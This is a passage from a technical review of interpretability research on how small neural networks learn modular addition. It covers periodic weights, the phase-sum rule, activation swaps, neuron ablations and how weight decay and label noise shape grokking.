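- Their modulus was 23 instead of 97. With 512 neurons and only 11 frequencies, they had about 47 neurons per frequency, compared with about five in Swaroop's main setup.
- Their network had no biases. Swaroop's had them, although after training they were very small, typically less than 2.5% of the height of the waves.
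- The learning rates were 0.0001 and 0.001, and the starting weights also differed.

No published experiment isolates the cause. Swaroop found the same shape for moduli from 61 to 149, but didn't test any as low as 23. When he increased the width from 16 to 512 neurons, the waves became squarer. This suggests that extra neurons alone don't produce cosines, but even his widest network had only about 11 neurons per frequency. He didn't test shared input weights, training on all pairs or other amounts of weight decay.

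The single-step calculation assumes complete data and gives the same result for shared input weights, so neither feature removes the initial push toward a flat top. If these features explain the difference, their effect must come later in training.

Two other groups' results for ReLU don't settle how close each neuron is to a single cosine. Morwani and colleagues found that the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power in their ReLU network, compared with 81% for a square wave and 100% for a cosine. The other 10% could be harmonics, noise or both. Their quadratic network came much closer to 100%, but it also had a different penalty on the weights, so the activation may not explain the whole difference.

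McCracken and colleagues fitted a sine wave in each input to the neurons' pre-activations, and found that the fits improved as the networks got wider. This and Swaroop's finding that wider networks have squarer waves can both be true. Harmonics with relative amplitudes of 0.22 and 0.07 make up only about 5% of a wave's power. If the noise falls by more than that as the width increases, a single sine wave fits better even as the wave gets squarer.

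### Neurons without a clear wave

Some neurons don't fit a wave of any shape. In Swaroop's ReLU networks, the periodicity scores form two groups, one above 7.5 and one below 5. He calls neurons in the upper group structured and the others unstructured. Moving the boundary anywhere between 6 and 9 reclassifies at most two neurons per network.

About 23 of the 256 neurons were unstructured. Setting their outputs to zero changed the accuracy by only 0.0004 on average, or about three of the roughly 6,600 unseen pairs. Their output weights were smaller than those of the structured neurons. These neurons lower a ReLU network's average IPR and periodicity but contribute little to its accuracy, so the averages understate how periodic the other neurons are.

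With some activations, the unstructured neurons, which no single cosine describes, still contribute to accuracy. When Swaroop kept only the structured neurons, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 95.6% with SiLU and from 99.6% to 98.5% with the quadratic activation.

In the quadratic networks, about 47% of neurons had near-zero input weights (all below 0.0001). Swaroop calls these neurons dead, and removing them did not change the accuracy. Of the active neurons, 81 were structured and about 55 were not.

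Dead neurons can distort the periodicity measurements. Both the IPR and Swaroop's score depend only on the relative heights of the waves, so a neuron can score highly even when its weights are almost zero. Before excluding dead neurons, Swaroop counted 151 structured neurons in the average quadratic network. About 70 of those were dead and had only a faint wave left in their weights.

None of the neurons were dead when the networks had just memorised the training pairs, so the dead neurons' weights must have shrunk later, probably because of weight decay. Doshi and colleagues point out that a quadratic neuron's gradient contains a product of its weights. If all of a neuron's weights halve, its gradient falls to about a quarter, but the weight-decay term only halves. Weight decay can therefore keep shrinking neurons that are already small. Doshi and colleagues used this argument to explain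 a more extreme case, where a weight decay of 20 made a whole network collapse after it had generalised. They saw such collapses only with optimisers that adapt their step sizes, such as AdamW.

Some quadratic neurons fall behind, according to He and colleagues, because neurons whose phases happen to start close to the phase-sum rule grow faster and soon dominate the output, which leaves the others too little error to learn from. The two effects could work together, with weight decay removing the neurons that fell behind, but Swaroop didn't test either explanation.

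## How are frequencies and phases spread across a trained network?

In a network built from Gromov's formulas, each neuron's three weight lists share a frequency, and every frequency occurs in the network. All neurons obey the phase-sum rule, and their input phases are drawn independently at random. Trained networks closely match the formulas' frequency pattern and phase-sum rule, with exceptions for some activations. Their phases cover the circle evenly, as random draws would, but seem to balance each other better.

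### One frequency for all three lists

Swaroop took the tallest wave in each of a neuron's three lists and compared their frequencies. In the ReLU networks, the three frequencies were equal for 95.94% of all neurons and for 100% of the structured ones, which have a clear wave. If the dominant frequencies were random, they would agree in only about one neuron out of 2,300. The frequencies differed in about 10 of the 256 neurons, all of them among the 23 or so unstructured ones. Roughly half of the unstructured neurons therefore also have a common frequency, though it barely stands out from the noise.

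Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derived a formula that explains why the lists agree. It applies to quadratic networks whose weights are still small. Let U, V and W be the heights of the waves at frequency k in a neuron's three lists, and α, β and γ their phases. If each list averages 0, then over all input pairs the neuron adds to the right answer's logit an average of

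½ · the sum over k of U · V · W · cos(α + β − γ)

A frequency contributes to the total only if it appears in all three lists. For a fixed sum of squared weights, the total is largest when all the weight is at one frequency, the three waves have equal heights, and their phases satisfy the phase-sum rule. With one-hot inputs, every frequency gives the same maximum, so a neuron's starting weights determine which one it learns.

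Networks with the quadratic activation, for which Gromov derived the formulas, fit this prediction less well than ReLU networks do. In Swaroop's quadratic networks, the three lists had the same dominant frequency in only about 70% of the 136 active neurons. The activation can't be the whole reason, because the quadratic neurons that Morwani and colleagues trained were almost pure cosines.

### How many frequencies a network uses

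The dominant frequencies in Swaroop's ReLU networks were spread roughly uniformly over 1 to 48. He et al. found all 11 frequencies in their network for p = 23. Gromov reports that trained networks with more than (p − 1)/2 neurons contain several copies of each wave, with different phases.

The most even counts come from a follow-up paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, in which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a quadratic network with 1,024 neurons and separate input weights to add pairs of numbers. The first numbers in each pair are added modulo 3 and the second modulo 5. This is equivalent to addition modulo 15, because each number from 0 to 14 has its own pair of remainders (8, for example, becomes 2 and 3). The neurons divided almost equally among the task's seven different nonzero frequencies.

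Neurons don't have to coordinate to spread evenly across frequencies. If each of the 1,024 neurons were randomly assigned one of the seven frequencies, each frequency would have about 146 neurons, give or take 11. In Swaroop's networks, 233 independent random assignments among 48 frequencies would leave an average of 0.36 frequencies unused. The follow-up proves that neurons do settle on frequencies this way under simplified training. If the starting weights have no preferred direction and the network's outputs stay small, each neuron is equally likely to end up at any of the frequencies.

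With an even modulus p, the frequency p/2 is again a special case. He and colleagues added a third number modulo 2, which makes the task equivalent to addition modulo 30. Neurons at frequency 15 then had a sign instead of a continuous phase, while neurons at the other 14 frequencies behaved as before.

The even spread also depends on how the inputs and answers are encoded. Kunin and colleagues trained an 18-neuron quadratic network with p = 20, encoding each number a as a fixed list of 20 values shifted by a places. The list was the sum of three cosines with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and amplitudes in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The network learned these frequencies one at a time, strongest first. A one-hot vector contains all frequencies equally strongly, so none has this advantage.

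The transformer that Nanda et al. analysed, by contrast, relied on only a few of the 56 frequencies available for p = 113. A few are enough for accuracy. To measure how omitting frequencies affects the loss, He et al. built networks from cosine formulas with p = 23 and 128 neurons, all of the same size. The table shows the cross-entropy loss averaged over the possible choices of frequencies.

| Frequencies used | Loss |
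|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Four frequencies already give a low loss, and the others mainly make the network more confident.

Leaving out frequencies matters much more with a squared-error loss. A bound by Kunin and colleagues implies that each missing frequency adds 2/p to the squared error, however many neurons the network has. For p = 97, a network with five frequencies and no unwanted terms would answer every pair correctly but still have a squared error of 0.89, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0.

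A likely reason for the contrast with the transformer is how the inputs enter the network. In a transformer, all neurons receive the numbers through one shared encoding, so each additional frequency takes up weights in that encoding. In the two-layer networks, each neuron has its own input lists, so a new frequency takes no more weights than a repeated one. None of these experiments tests this explanation. The loss doesn't explain the contrast, because Swaroop and He et al. also used cross-entropy and still found every frequency.

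### How closely neurons obey the phase-sum rule

Gromov calculated α + β − γ for each neuron of several trained networks and plotted the values as histograms. The rule predicts 0 for every neuron, and every histogram has a strong peak at 0. The peak is sharper for networks trained with AdamW than for those trained with plain gradient descent.

Swaroop summarised the fit in a single number, the circular correlation between α + β and γ. An ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't work for angles, because it would treat 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart. The usual circular version measures each angle's distance from the average direction and takes the sine of that distance. With x for α + β, y for γ, and x̄ and ȳ for their average directions,

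r = Σ sin(x − x̄) · sin(y − ȳ) / √(Σ sin²(x − x̄) · Σ sin²(y − ȳ))

The result is 1 if y always equals x, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Swaroop obtained 0.9986 for the structured neurons of the ReLU networks.

If the values of x are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation r is about the average cosine of the neurons' deviations from the rule, which is also the factor by which the deviations weaken the signal. A correlation of 0.9986 then corresponds to a typical deviation of about 3 degrees and a signal loss of 0.14%. A circular correlation can't detect a shift that is the same for all neurons, but the points in Swaroop's plots lie on the line γ = α + β, which rules out such a shift.

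Swaroop repeated the measurement for other activations, with three runs each.

| Activation | Neurons whose lists share a frequency | Correlation, all neurons | Correlation, structured neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 95% | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| GELU | 92% | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| SiLU | 96% | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Tanh | 99% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Quadratic | 71% | 0.90 | 0.940 |
| Quadratic, without dead neurons | 70% | 0.94 | above 0.999 |

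The correlation of 0.940 for the quadratic activation is misleading because it includes dead neurons, whose phases are mostly noise. When Swaroop excluded them, the correlation rose above 0.999.

The rule also held almost exactly for structured neurons at every width from 96 to 512 and for all seven other moduli Swaroop tried, from 61 to 149.

A network doesn't need such a precise fit to reach zero error. Kunin and colleagues derived the exact conditions for the lowest squared error at one frequency, and these require only that the neurons' deviations cancel on average. For example, one neuron could be 20 degrees above the rule and another of the same size 20 degrees below. Their combined signal would be 6% weaker than that of two neurons that fit the rule exactly, so they would need larger weights to produce the same signal. Weight decay penalises larger weights, which may be why Gromov's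 peaks are sharper with AdamW, an optimiser that normally includes weight decay. AdamW also adapts its step sizes, and no experiment separates the two effects.

### Why tanh is an exception

For tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation with outputs between −1 and 1, the correlation is close to 0 even among structured neurons. Swaroop's plot shows two parallel lines instead of one because some neurons satisfy γ = α + β and others satisfy γ = α + β + 180°. When Swaroop treated angles 180° apart as equal, the correlation rose to 0.967.

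Swaroop left explaining the second line to future work, but a symmetry of tanh accounts for it. Negating tanh's input negates its output, so a neuron computes the same thing if all three of its lists and its bias change sign. Changing a cosine's sign shifts its phase by half a turn, so α + β shifts by a full turn and γ by only half a turn. The same computation can therefore appear on either line, and random starting weights make both equally likely.

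This symmetry also means that a tanh neuron can't work exactly as the formulas describe. The signal depends on the product 2uv, and the neuron produces nothing like it unless its total includes a constant, which can come from a bias or from input weights that don't average 0. The product's sign is the opposite of the constant's, so when the constant is positive, the output wave has to turn by 180 degrees to compensate. If this explanation is right, the sign of the constant should predict which line a neuron lies on, and one could check this in networks like Swaroop's.

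### Are the waves equally tall?

In Gromov's construction, all waves have the same height. In the ReLU network of He and colleagues, the 512 input waves have nearly the same height, as do the 512 output waves, so no neuron dominates the result. Swaroop also describes the heights in the trained ReLU networks as uniform, although the unstructured neurons have smaller output weights than the others.

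With the quadratic activation, this prediction fails because many neurons die or end up much smaller than the others. The follow-up by He and colleagues avoids the problem by fixing the total size of each list while the network learns its frequencies and phases. Its neurons are therefore equally large by design, so their equal sizes aren't evidence that training makes neurons equally large.

Gromov's formulas also give the three lists of a single neuron the same height. The formula by Kunin et al. suggests that training should produce roughly equal heights too, at least for a quadratic neuron early in plain gradient descent. Each height grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so the squared heights U², V² and W² all increase at the same rate. If the heights start small, they end up nearly equal. Under the growth equations of He and colleagues with shared input weights, the square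 of the input height instead grows twice as fast as the square of the output height, so the input wave ends up about 1.4 times as tall.

### Even phases and random phases

He et al. examined the neurons at one frequency in their ReLU network, where each neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs. The phases covered the circle nearly uniformly, and the averages of the cosine and sine of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all close to 0.

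Each of these multiples matters for cancelling unwanted terms. As in the quadratic network with shared input weights, some terms have leftover phases of 2φ and 4φ. ReLU adds others, because it is the sum of a linear part and an absolute value:

ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2

The linear part can't add the two inputs, and it produces unwanted terms with leftover phases of φ and 3φ. The linear part cancels across the network if the averages for φ and 3φ are 0.

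He et al. describe the phases as independent and uniformly distributed, but these measurements support only uniformity. With this network's roughly 47 neurons per frequency, the average cosine would typically be about 0.1 away from 0 if the phases were independent and random, and exactly 0 if they were evenly spaced. Both count as "close to zero", so the averages don't show whether training spaces the phases more evenly than chance would.

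Even spacing is a stronger condition than a uniform distribution. For n neurons of equal height with independent phases, the arrow sum behind each unwanted term has a typical length of √n, which is about 2.4 for six neurons. If the phases are evenly spaced in the right pattern, the sum is 0. A histogram of many phases could look equally flat in both cases, but evenly spaced phases aren't independent, because each one must fall in the gap left by the others.

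Even partial balance can replace many neurons, because halving the random remainder improves the signal-to-noise ratio as much as quadrupling the width. Based on Swaroop's results for ReLU, handwritten cosine networks would need roughly 290 neurons to match the 99% accuracy that trained ones reach with 192. If balance alone accounted for this difference, the trained networks' remainder would have to be only about a fifth smaller than with random phases.

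Gromov states that the phases of trained networks are not independent. The clearest evidence is the Fourier transform of the logits for the answer 6. In the handwritten network, the unwanted terms leave weaker peaks in this transform. Those peaks are not visible in a network trained with gradient descent, so its unwanted terms must be much smaller.

The follow-up by He and colleagues appears to contradict this. They found that the two input phases were uniformly distributed and independent, both of each other and across neurons, and proved that this must happen in their setting. But their training procedure prevents neurons from adjusting to each other. In the first stage, the network's outputs are so small that each neuron learns almost independently of the others. The second stage fixes the phases and changes only the neurons' sizes. Gromov's networks had no such restriction, so their neurons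 could keep adjusting their phases in response to the remaining error.

Kunin and colleagues describe what this joint adjustment should lead to. In their analysis, neurons first align with a frequency separately and then reduce the squared error together. At one frequency, the error is lowest only if all eight unwanted terms vanish. Six or more neurons can achieve this, and for any even number n of them, Kunin et al. give a pattern:

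- The output phases are evenly spaced, 360/n degrees apart.
- The difference α − β alternates between 0 and 180 degrees from one neuron to the next.

For n = 6, these are the same six neurons as in Tian's exact solution, in reverse order. The pattern also gives exact solutions for groups of eight, ten or more, so a trained network doesn't need exactly six neurons at a frequency to cancel its unwanted terms.

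In the 18-neuron experiment, the neurons formed groups by frequency and spread their phases within each group, as the analysis predicts. Each of the three frequencies had six neurons on average.

The unwanted terms can cancel even when the phases are unevenly spaced, because the heights of the waves also affect the balance. In the conditions that Kunin et al. derived, the length of each arrow is a product of heights, such as U · V · W for the term in a + b + c. For example, an arrow of length 1 at 0 degrees cancels two arrows of length 0.71 at 135 and 225 degrees. Phase histograms are therefore a poor test of balance when the heights vary, as they do with the quadratic activation.

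A better test would calculate the arrow sums for each frequency of a trained network, including the heights, and compare them with the sums for random phases. Tian's experiments come closest to this. About 95% of the single-frequency groups in them split into the factors of a balanced solution, which would hardly ever happen with independent random phases. But this result doesn't show how well phases balance with less training data or with cross-entropy.

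## Does a trained network still work when its weights are replaced by ideal waves?

ReLU networks trained on clean data still work when pure cosines replace all their weights, with accuracy staying above 99.9%. Researchers have tested whether trained networks compute with their waves by rebuilding the weights, removing some of the neurons and changing the activation function.

### Rebuilding a network from its frequencies and phases

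Swaroop took four numbers from each neuron of a trained ReLU network: the frequency of the tallest wave in its first input list, and one phase for each of its three lists. He then discarded the weights, rebuilt every list as a wave of height 1, and set the biases to 0. With p = 97 and 256 neurons, the original network has 74,496 weights, while the rebuilt one depends on 1,024 numbers. He used cosines for the output waves. He tried both cosines and square waves for the input waves, because the input weights of his ReLU networks are nearly square.

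He did this at the end of training and also when training accuracy first reached 99%, before grokking. In some runs he had replaced part of the training answers with random wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over 15 runs.

| Wrong training answers | End: trained | End: cosines | End: square inputs | Early: trained | Early: cosines | Early: square inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
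| 0% | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% | 0.00% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 0.04% | 72.3% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 0.10% | 61.4% | 67.6% |

The match between 99.98% and 99.96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two networks that solve the task agree on nearly every pair, however they work inside. Handwritten networks are a more informative comparison. With 256 ReLU neurons, cosine weights and random phases, they average 97.9%, which is about 50 times as many errors as the rebuilt networks make. Both have the same number of neurons and the same wave shape and height, so the difference must come from the frequencies and phases learned in training. The handwritten networks already spread their frequencies evenly, so the phases are the likely reason. This supports Gromov's view that trained phases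 cancel the unwanted terms better than random ones do.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, replaced the network's outputs instead of its weights. They fitted a trigonometric function to the logits of ReLU networks with two hidden layers and p = 31. The fitted function alone classified every unseen pair correctly, even when the networks came from a modified training method and averaged only 97.6% accuracy themselves. Some of those networks' errors therefore came from the parts of the logits that the fit left out.

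### Was the algorithm there before grokking?

Swaroop concludes from the early networks that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The trained networks themselves show no sign of it at that stage. Their accuracy is 0.00%, below the about 1% expected from guessing.

This may be because each answer occurs exactly once in every row and column of the addition table, so the right answer for an unseen cell never appears among the training cells in its row or column. A network that favours answers it has seen with a or with b will therefore favour wrong ones. Wrong training answers occasionally put the right answer for an unseen cell into its row or column, which fits the slight rise to 0.10% in the last line.

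Rebuilding changes these networks a great deal. In the three early ReLU networks analysed in detail, no neuron had a clear wave. The tallest waves in a neuron's three lists had the same frequency in only 16% of neurons. The average periodicity score was 2.57, which is within the range for random weights. At that score, the tallest wave has only about a tenth of a list's power. The recipe deletes the rest of the power, gives all three lists one frequency and makes every wave equally tall. Any of these steps could add something that the network lacked.

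A control experiment rules out the simplest version of this objection. When Swaroop applied the recipe to random weights, the rebuilt network was right on about 1 pair in 97, no better than guessing. It had perfect waves, matching frequencies and equal heights, but its output phases were unrelated to its input phases. The recipe doesn't supply the phase-sum rule, so any relation between the phases must come from training.

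The control doesn't show how precise that relation has to be, and the answer is not very. In the early ReLU networks, the circular correlation between α + β and γ was 0.68 over all neurons. (The phases presumably all refer to the first list's frequency, since the correlation could otherwise hardly exceed 0.16.) A correlation of 0.68 corresponds to a typical error of nearly 50 degrees. It weakens the signal to about 68% of its full strength and leaves the noise unchanged, so 256 such neurons do the work of

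256 × 0.68² ≈ 118

neurons that obey the rule exactly. Handwritten networks with square input waves reach 65% with 96 neurons and 80% with 128, so one would expect about 75% here. The three rebuilt networks averaged 85%. A rough tendency in the phases, multiplied by a few hundred neurons, is therefore enough to explain most of the result.

The effect is even stronger with the quadratic activation. The early correlation was 0.86, which makes 256 neurons equivalent to about 189. Handwritten quadratic networks of that width are almost perfect, and the rebuilt networks scored 100.0% when the originals scored 0.0%.

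### How much the equal heights contribute

To separate the effect of the heights, Swaroop repeated the experiment with heights, offsets and biases taken from the trained networks. This made little difference at the end of training. With 30% wrong answers, the accuracy of the version with square input waves fell from 95.8% to 95.1%. On the early clean networks, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 55.2%, and that of the cosine version fell from 81.0% to 44.8%. Equal heights therefore account for at least 30 percentage points of the early accuracy.

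Even the 55.2% figure probably makes the early networks look better than they are. The heights of the ideal waves came from the 90th percentile of a list's positive weights and the 10th percentile of its negative ones. These percentiles measure the overall size of the weights, and at this stage most of that size does not come from the chosen wave. A neuron with a faint wave and a lot of noise therefore still gets a tall ideal wave.

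A fairer test would keep each wave at its trained height and delete only the other frequencies. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports such a test on ReLU networks with p = 113, though only after 200,000 training steps. For each neuron, the filter finds the tallest wave in the output list and keeps only that frequency in all three lists, with its trained heights and phases. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the networks had seen correct answers for only about 1,280 of the 12,769 pairs. The filtered networks could still reach nearly perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. So by the end of training, deleting the other frequencies is enough, without correcting the heights.

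The leftover frequencies, used as a network of their own, mostly reproduced the wrong training answers and contributed little on unseen pairs. One can't treat the two parts as shares of the original, though, because their outputs don't add up to its output. With a quadratic neuron, for example, a total of g from the main wave and r from the rest gives

(g + r)² = g² + 2gr + r²

The filtered network computes g² and the leftover network r², but neither contains 2gr.

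The closest evidence for the period before grokking comes from Nanda and colleagues, who restricted a transformer to its five key frequencies at many points during training and found that this improved its accuracy. They conclude that the model first learns a solution that would generalise without the noise, and later removes the noise.

So the claim that the algorithm is already there before grokking is right about the frequencies and roughly right about the phases. Someone who knows that the task calls for waves can extract both from an early network. But the network can't yet use them to answer unseen pairs, because interference from the rest of its weights is too strong. Removing that interference is a large part of what the network still has to learn.

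A gradient calculation in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* explains why the phases come to follow the phase-sum rule so early, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* doesn't explain. The calculation applies while the weights are still small. A random label is equally likely to be any answer, so on average it doesn't push the waves in any direction. With 30% random labels, the average push has the same direction as with clean data and 70% of the strength. As a neuron's strongest wave grows under this push, its phases approach the phase-sum rule. Random labels also add fluctuations, which are larger with more random labels or fewer training pairs. This fits Swaroop's measurements at the end of training. More wrong answers left fewer neurons with a clear wave, but in those neurons the correlation between the phases was at least 0.996 at every noise level.

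### Removing neurons

Rebuilding tests whether the waves are sufficient for the task. Removing neurons tests whether the trained network needs them.

Doshi and colleagues trained their 500-neuron quadratic network on half of the table, with 35% of the training answers (about 1,650 of 4,704) replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned almost all of these wrong answers and still got almost all unseen pairs right.

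The trained network's neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR (weights concentrated on one frequency) and one with low IPR. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time, starting with either the highest or the lowest IPR.

| Neurons removed first | Accuracy on corrupted labels | Accuracy on other training pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR | falls | stays high | stays high |
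| Highest IPR | stays high | falls | falls |

Without the low-IPR neurons, overall training accuracy settled at about 65%, the share of training pairs with correct labels. The network no longer reproduced the incorrect labels but still performed modular addition.

The network must have used its periodic neurons to compute the answers for most of the correctly labelled training pairs. It could have memorised these answers, as it did the wrong ones, but removing the high-IPR neurons made it fail on these pairs as well as the unseen ones.

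The logits show how the two groups compete. For a pair with a corrupted label, the logits peak at both that label and the true sum. In this network the peak at the corrupted label was higher. In a run with moderate weight decay the two peaks were about equal, and the network reproduced only some of the corrupted labels. Removing its high-IPR neurons made it reproduce more of them, as expected if those neurons support the true sum.

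The low-IPR neurons do more than memorise. Doshi and colleagues also tracked the loss and found that, with little or no weight decay, these neurons help cancel the unwanted terms produced by the periodic neurons. Removing them hardly affects accuracy but can increase the loss. With strong weight decay, they report that extra peaks in the periodic neurons' own spectra cancel these terms instead. Tian's mixed solution, in which some output lists contain additional waves, shows one way this can work.

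So part of what looks like noise around a trained neuron's cosine may be a correction. Replacing the weights with pure waves removes any such correction, and because Swaroop reports only accuracy, his results don't show how much the loss increases.

### Rule and memory in the same neurons

Not all networks divide cleanly into two groups. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* also tried to recover the rule from ReLU networks by keeping only the neurons with the highest IPR, choosing the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of pairs. This helped, especially when few labels were wrong, but far less than filtering the frequencies of all neurons. Filtering the selected neurons afterwards didn't close the gap, so the discarded neurons must have contained useful waves too, mixed with the weights that stored wrong answers.

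Swaroop's results with ReLU networks suggest the same conclusion. As the share of wrong answers rises, more neurons have intermediate periodicity scores, and the gap between structured and unstructured neurons disappears.

The network of Doshi and colleagues used a quadratic activation and squared-error loss, whereas these networks used ReLU and cross-entropy. Their network was also correct on unseen pairs before they removed any neurons, so their experiment couldn't show how much of the rule is stored in the low-IPR neurons of a network that fails on unseen pairs.

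### Swapping the activation

He et al. took their trained ReLU network with p = 23 and shared input weights, kept its weights fixed, and replaced ReLU with other activation functions. The last column of the table follows from a calculation below.

| Activation applied to the total t | Accuracy | Loss | Height of false peaks relative to the true peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1/3 |
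| absolute value of t | 100% | 0.000 | 1/3 |
| t² | 100% | 0.000 | 1/2 |
| t⁴ | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2/3 |
| t⁸ | 100% | 0.051 | 4/5 |
| eᵗ | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| log(1 + e²ᵗ) | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | |
| t | 4.1% | 4.25 | no true peak |
| t³ | 3.6% | 3.89 | no true peak |

Guessing would give 4.3%, so the network cannot add with t or t³. These two differ from the others in their symmetry. An even function, such as t², has the same value at t and −t, while an odd function, such as t³, changes sign.

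Two neurons of the same frequency whose input phases φ are half a turn apart have totals t and −t, but their output lists are the same because the output phase is 2φ. An odd activation makes their contributions cancel exactly, and an even one makes them equal. Since this network's phases cover the circle nearly evenly, every neuron has a partner about half a turn away.

The expansion into waves leads to the same conclusion. With m = πk(a + b)/p + φ and d = πk(a − b)/p, the total of a neuron with waves of height 1 is

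t = 2 cos m · cos d

At the right answer, the output wave has the angle 2m. The activation must therefore produce a wave in 2m for the phases to cancel and leave a signal. Squaring does this, and cubing doesn't:

cos²m = ½ + ½ cos 2m

cos³m = ¾ cos m + ¼ cos 3m

Higher powers follow the same pattern. Even powers contain a wave in 2m. Odd powers contain only waves in odd multiples of m, and multiplying these by the output wave always leaves some multiple of φ, which averages out across the neurons.

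Most activations are the sum of an even and an odd part. ReLU, for example, is the sum of |t|/2 and t/2. Only the even part contributes to the network's output, which also explains why replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss. The even part doubles from |t|/2 to |t|, which doubles the correct answer's margin over the others.

The factor cos d explains why the loss rises again for high powers. It produces the false peaks that come with shared input weights. For any even power n, and for the absolute value with n = 1, their height relative to the true peak is

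n/(n + 2)

The true peak remains the highest, so accuracy stays at 100%, but the peak's relative lead shrinks from a half with t² to a fifth with t⁸. The losses rise as this lead shrinks, although they also depend on how each power rescales the logits.

The failure with t³ as the activation is more informative than the failure with t. No weights could solve the task with t, so that failure isn't evidence about what training found. A cubic network could solve it with different weights. For example, if the input lists included a constant h, (t + h)³ would contain the term 3ht², which supplies a signal. The failure with t³ therefore shows that these weights' totals contain waves but no useful constant, and that their phases are balanced well enough to cancel the odd part.

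He and colleagues trained this network on every pair with correct labels, so it had no wrong answers to memorise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports a similar swap for networks that had wrong labels in their training data. It replaces ReLU with a reversed version that outputs the size of negative totals and 0 for positive ones. This flips the sign of ReLU's odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, but the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong training labels. The memorised answers must therefore depend partly on the odd part, which the rule doesn't use.

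The same symmetry probably explains why rebuilding failed only for tanh. Swaroop's trained tanh networks got 99.6% of unseen pairs right, but their rebuilt versions got only about 0.8%. The recipe sets the biases to 0 and keeps only the waves, which removes the constant that an odd activation like tanh needs in its summed input to produce a signal.

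## When does training reach these weights, and when does it end elsewhere?

Training usually reaches periodic weights if the network has enough hidden neurons and trains for long enough on enough of the p² pairs. Otherwise it can end at weights that fit the training pairs but fail on the rest. Very strong weight decay can also make a network lose a solution it had found.

### Data, time and width

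Gromov's networks never generalised when the training set contained too small a share of the addition table. The critical share is hard to measure because training takes much longer near it, so a run that seems to have failed may be unfinished. AdamW needed less data than plain gradient descent, but Gromov couldn't rule out that plain gradient descent would also succeed with about 20% of the table after an extremely long run. The critical share falls as p grows, and it also depends on which pairs the training set contains.

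In all of these runs, the training loss first falls slowly, then either levels off or begins to fall slightly faster. If it levels off, the network keeps its memorising solution and the loss on unseen pairs stays near its peak. If it falls faster, the periodic weights form at that point.

Gromov's networks needed no regularisation (weight decay and other methods that discourage memorising), though it reduced the data and the number of steps required. But Gromov used the quadratic activation and squared error, and Doshi and colleagues found that networks need more regularisation with ReLU, and much more with cross-entropy.

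The last part of training can also be very slow. In the grokking run of He and colleagues, the network had memorised its training pairs by about step 2,200. The loss and weight decay together then cleaned up its frequencies until about step 10,000. After that, the loss had almost no gradient, and weight decay alone slowly raised the accuracy on unseen pairs to 100%.

When Doshi and colleagues increased the width from 500 to 5,000, their ReLU networks improved drastically, but their quadratic networks generalised slightly less well. Doshi and colleagues attribute this decline to the greater capacity to memorise.

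The outcome of training also depends on the rule. Gromov's networks reached about 97% accuracy on a² + ab + b² modulo p, but 100% only when they trained on more than 95% of the table. On a³ + ab² + b, accuracy on unseen pairs never rose above 1%, even with 90% of the table. Neither rule has the form F(f₁(a) + f₂(b)), for which Gromov's formulas give the weights.

### Wrong labels and weight decay

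Doshi and colleagues trained quadratic networks with p = 97 and 500 neurons on 10% to 90% of the addition table, with 0% to 90% of the training labels randomized. They repeated this grid with different amounts of weight decay and classified each network by its accuracy after 2,000 steps. The table gives their thresholds for 35% random labels. The weight decay values in the last column are for networks trained on half of the addition table.

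| Outcome | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Accuracy on training pairs | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | no weight decay |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70% to 90% | weight decay 5 |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | weight decay 15 |
| Forgetting | below 90% | below 90% | weight decay 20 |
| Memorisation | below 90% | at least 90% | very little data or very many wrong labels |

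"Inversion" means the network does better on unseen pairs than on its training pairs, because it gives the true sum where the training label was wrong. Partial inversion also occurs without regularisation if the training set is large enough.

Weight decay also moves the boundary between memorisation and coexistence, so that networks generalise from less data. This boundary depends on the 2,000-step limit, since some of the memorising networks might have generalised later. The categories are unreliable when few labels are wrong. With 5% random labels, a network that memorises none of them is right on about 95% of its training pairs, which meets the thresholds for both coexistence and full inversion.

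Other forms of regularisation have partly similar effects. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training. Doshi and colleagues argue that it favours periodic solutions because several neurons share each frequency, so losing one does little harm. Very strong dropout leaves the network with too few working neurons even to memorise the training data, an outcome they call confusion. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, keeps the non-periodic neurons but reduces their influence on the logits.

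Forgetting is the collapse under strong weight decay described earlier, though at the end of training it looks like confusion. With a weight decay of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, the usual form of AdamW removes 20% of every weight at each step, and gradient updates have to replace what is lost.

Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only in networks that had already generalised. They tentatively suggest that once a network has generalised, the targets cancel out of the gradient, so the gradient falls off faster as the weights shrink. But the targets also cancel for a network that has memorised its training pairs, so this can't be the whole reason.

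### Other weights that fit every pair

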